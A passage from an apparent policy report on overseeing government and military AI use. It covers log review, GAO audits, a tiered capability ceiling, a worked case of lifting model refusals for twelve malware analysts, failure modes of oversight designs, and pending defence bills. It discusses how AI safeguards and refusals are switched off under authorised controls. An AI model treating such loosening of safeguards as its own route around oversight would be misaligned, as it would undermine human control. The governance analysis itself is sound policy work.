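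Somebody also has to decide what counts as suspicious. The agency could write rules that leave out the shortcuts it likes to take, while a court that doesn't know the agency's work will write rules that flag the wrong things. Reviewing the flags afterwards avoids delay, but by the time the court sees them, an abusive search will already have produced its results.

#### Audits by the Government Accountability Office

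The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. An auditor could check a sample of the log against each user's permissions, or count the people who still have access after changing jobs. These audits can catch bad security before it causes a leak, and they take up little of users' time. But auditors usually report months after the event, too late to stop a coup or an unlawful raid.

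Forethought wants Congress to expand the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security work. It also wants whistleblowers in that field to be able to speak to Congress more easily. The two proposals complement each other because an auditor who samples one request in 10,000 will probably miss a single abuse unless one of the offender's colleagues says where to look.

#### Equal access for legislatures and courts

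Inspectors cannot read a million log entries by hand. If the executive has AI models that write reports, justify decisions and search records in seconds, Congress and the courts will need comparable models to check that work. Forethought recommends training, custom tools and technical fellowships for both branches.

Overseers seldom need a model with fewer refusals, because they mostly read and compare documents. They would need the military version only to test it against the public one, and a few staff with security clearances could do this through hosted accounts. Giving every congressional office the military version would create hundreds of new logins that could be stolen, and would also make it easier for politicians to misuse the model.

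Equal access reduces the executive's secrecy somewhat but slows its work only a little. The access is useless if agencies refuse to share their logs, because a better model cannot analyse records it doesn't have.

### A ceiling for everyone

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a level of capability above which nobody should build or deploy an AI system. This limit would apply to governments too.

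Below this ceiling, systems would fall into three tiers. Anyone could download those in Tier 1, which are for learning. Users of Tier 2, for research and development, might have to register and accept monitoring. Tier 3, for frontier systems, would be open only to vetted organisations with approved purposes. Toh and Jain rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and record of safety (S). The highest rating determines the tier:

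T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model of moderate capability that acts only with human confirmation might score 2 on the first scale and 1 on the second. If the provider offers it for military operations, it scores 3 on the other two scales, and its overall score is the highest of the four, 3. Military use therefore leads to stricter controls under this scheme, whereas in practice government variants often have looser ones.

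Toh and Jain also rate the breadth of access, X, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous downloads). X may not exceed a limit, B, which falls as capability, autonomy or consequences rise and reaches zero at the ceiling.

Tier 3 users would have hosted access or a similar controlled arrangement, and the operator could log their use and revoke their access. Claude on the Department of War's own systems would not qualify, because Anthropic cannot withdraw it.

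A ceiling is the most complete protection against leaks and abuse, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist, but it also rules out every good use of the forbidden capability. Toh and Jain leave the question of where to set the ceiling to a companion report. They acknowledge that some developers will publish their weights regardless, that regulators would have to cooperate across borders, and that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. A state that obeyed the ceiling while a rival secretly ignored it could be severely disadvantaged.

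### An agency that wants help with malware

Suppose an agency with 2,000 employees protects government networks, and 12 of them analyse malware that intruders leave behind. The public model often refuses to explain the malware's code, so the agency asks the provider for a version without refusals.

The agency should first measure the problem. It could send 200 old samples to the public model and count how many the model refuses to explain. If the model refuses four, the analysts can examine those by hand, but 120 refusals would give them a strong case for an exception.

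The provider could respond by giving all 2,000 employees a general government variant. Or it could lift only the refusals that block malware analysis, and only for the 12 analysts for 90 days. The table compares the two options over a year. An account-day is one account open for one day. The comparison uses an invented 0.1% chance per year that any given account is stolen, and assumes that thefts are independent.

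| | General variant | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | Everything | Explaining and decoding malware |
| **Staff** | 2,000 | 12 |
| **Duration** | All year | 90 days |
| **Account-days** | 730,000 | 1,080 |
| **Chance of at least one stolen login** | 86% | 0.3% |

If the agency renewed the limited permission all year, the chance of a stolen login would rise to about 1.2%. A thief could also do less with the login, because the model would still refuse to help with a nerve agent or a list of protesters.

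If a runtime filter is blocking the analysts, the provider can grant the permission by switching the filter off for the 12 accounts. If the model itself has learned to refuse, the provider has to supply a model with different training. In either case, the agency could join an existing programme for vetted private defenders instead of asking for a special version.

An analyst may need to write a working attack to test whether a repair stops it. The permission could allow this inside an isolated test network once a second analyst has approved it. Using the captured malware against a foreign government would need separate authority. Gillibrand's bill makes a similar distinction. It limits the use of AI to analyse information about Americans, such as the stolen passwords a malware sample may contain, but exempts malware analysis that protects military networks. Before the Pentagon could use AI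 in operations likely to affect computers outside its own systems, however, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve that type of use.

Responding to an intrusion at two in the morning may take more than 12 people. A duty officer could add staff without waiting for the provider, as long as the system immediately notified an inspector, who would review the log the next day. The extra accounts would close automatically after 48 hours.

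Secrecy is a harder problem. If a spy copied the malware from a foreign ministry, sending it to a commercial service could expose the spy. The agency would then need a classified service with cleared staff, or an open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face used, on the agency's own machines. No provider could watch the open-weight model for misuse, and the agency's own log would be the only record.

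That alternative also limits how demanding the procedure can be, because if permission takes six weeks, analysts will download a model that doesn't need it. Forethought accepts that rules can slow adoption and prefers those that add safeguards without much loss of capability. For malware analysis, named accounts and an expiry date add very little burden. A general variant would still be better suited to tasks nobody foresaw, and an agency that needed 40 different exceptions in a month of war might reasonably ask for a broader one with a short time limit.

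### Guards, complexity and failure

The critics of key escrow asked who would guard the keys, how complex the system would be, and what would happen when it failed. The same questions apply to the ten designs.

| Design | Who guards it | Complexity | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission for a task** | Provider and agency administrators | Moderate | The task grows until it covers everything |
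| **Hosted access** | Provider or cloud partner | Low | An outage stops every user at once |
| **Provider-run safeguards** | Provider's cleared staff | High | Misuse goes unseen, or lawful work stops |
| **Two-person approval** | Two officials | Low | The second approves without reading |
| **Expiry date** | Provider, or the agency if it holds the weights | Low | Renewal becomes automatic, or an old copy keeps running |
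| **Logs as federal records** | Agency and National Archives | Moderate | A spy learns what the agency is investigating |
| **Automatic flags** | Court or committee, and whoever writes the rules | High | False alarms hide real ones |
| **GAO audits** | Congress's auditors | Moderate | The findings come too late |
| **Equal access** | Security staff in each branch | Moderate | Thieves have more logins to steal |
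| **Ceiling** | Regulators in every capable country | Very high | One developer passes it in secret |

An agency that adopted all of these designs would have a system at least as complicated as key escrow, with many clerks, readers and emergency procedures for an attacker to exploit. The simplest designs also provide much of the protection. Hosted accounts for named staff, with expiry dates, reduce the risk from leaks and need no new institution. An account that the agency forgets to renew fails safely, because the public version's refusals return.

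Those simple designs do little to stop an agency from exceeding its authority, because its own managers choose the staff and request the renewals. Someone outside the agency has to read the log to catch that. This outside review adds complexity, which is most worthwhile where the possible abuse is most serious, as in surveillance of Americans or the use of force, and least worthwhile in a malware laboratory.

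### Laws and bills

In the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2026, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress has already told the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing its models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The 2028 requirement would therefore not cover a model for 12 malware analysts or a very powerful model reserved for a few commanders.

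The act also requires a framework for protecting AI systems against insider threats, tampering and similar dangers, which the Pentagon must apply to its contractors. The officials who write it have to weigh better security against slower development. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that officials will favour speed, because Hegseth declared in his January memorandum that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

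The act for fiscal year 2027 could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons and military AI. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records might have helped investigators after Minab, if the final rules covered targeting software as well as weapons. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

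Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's testing office would check that these systems work, but the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators.

The House committee's draft is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would require the new policy to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. A subcommittee print from the House Armed Services Committee also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

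Gillibrand's separate bill comes closest to answering all four questions. For high-risk uses, such as support for lethal targeting, the Pentagon would have to keep logs good enough for an investigation and identify the people accountable. Operators would need clear procedures for switching the system off. Congress would normally be notified of a new type of use at least 15 days before it began or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours after.

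The bill would also require a company that supplies a frontier model to report the theft of its weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The company might never discover the theft of a copy on the Pentagon's own network, so the Pentagon would have to tell Congress within seven days of any theft it discovered itself.

The bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to map the associations or movements of Americans inside the United States. The ban would cover the use of purchased location records, whichever company supplied the model. The bill exempts activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented justification, but it is unclear whether this exemption applies to every banned use on the list or only to the last one. The ban would apply to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not to the FBI.

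The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the bill the same month in protest at the handling of the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The bill was still in dispute on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove a measure on developing weapons technology with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).
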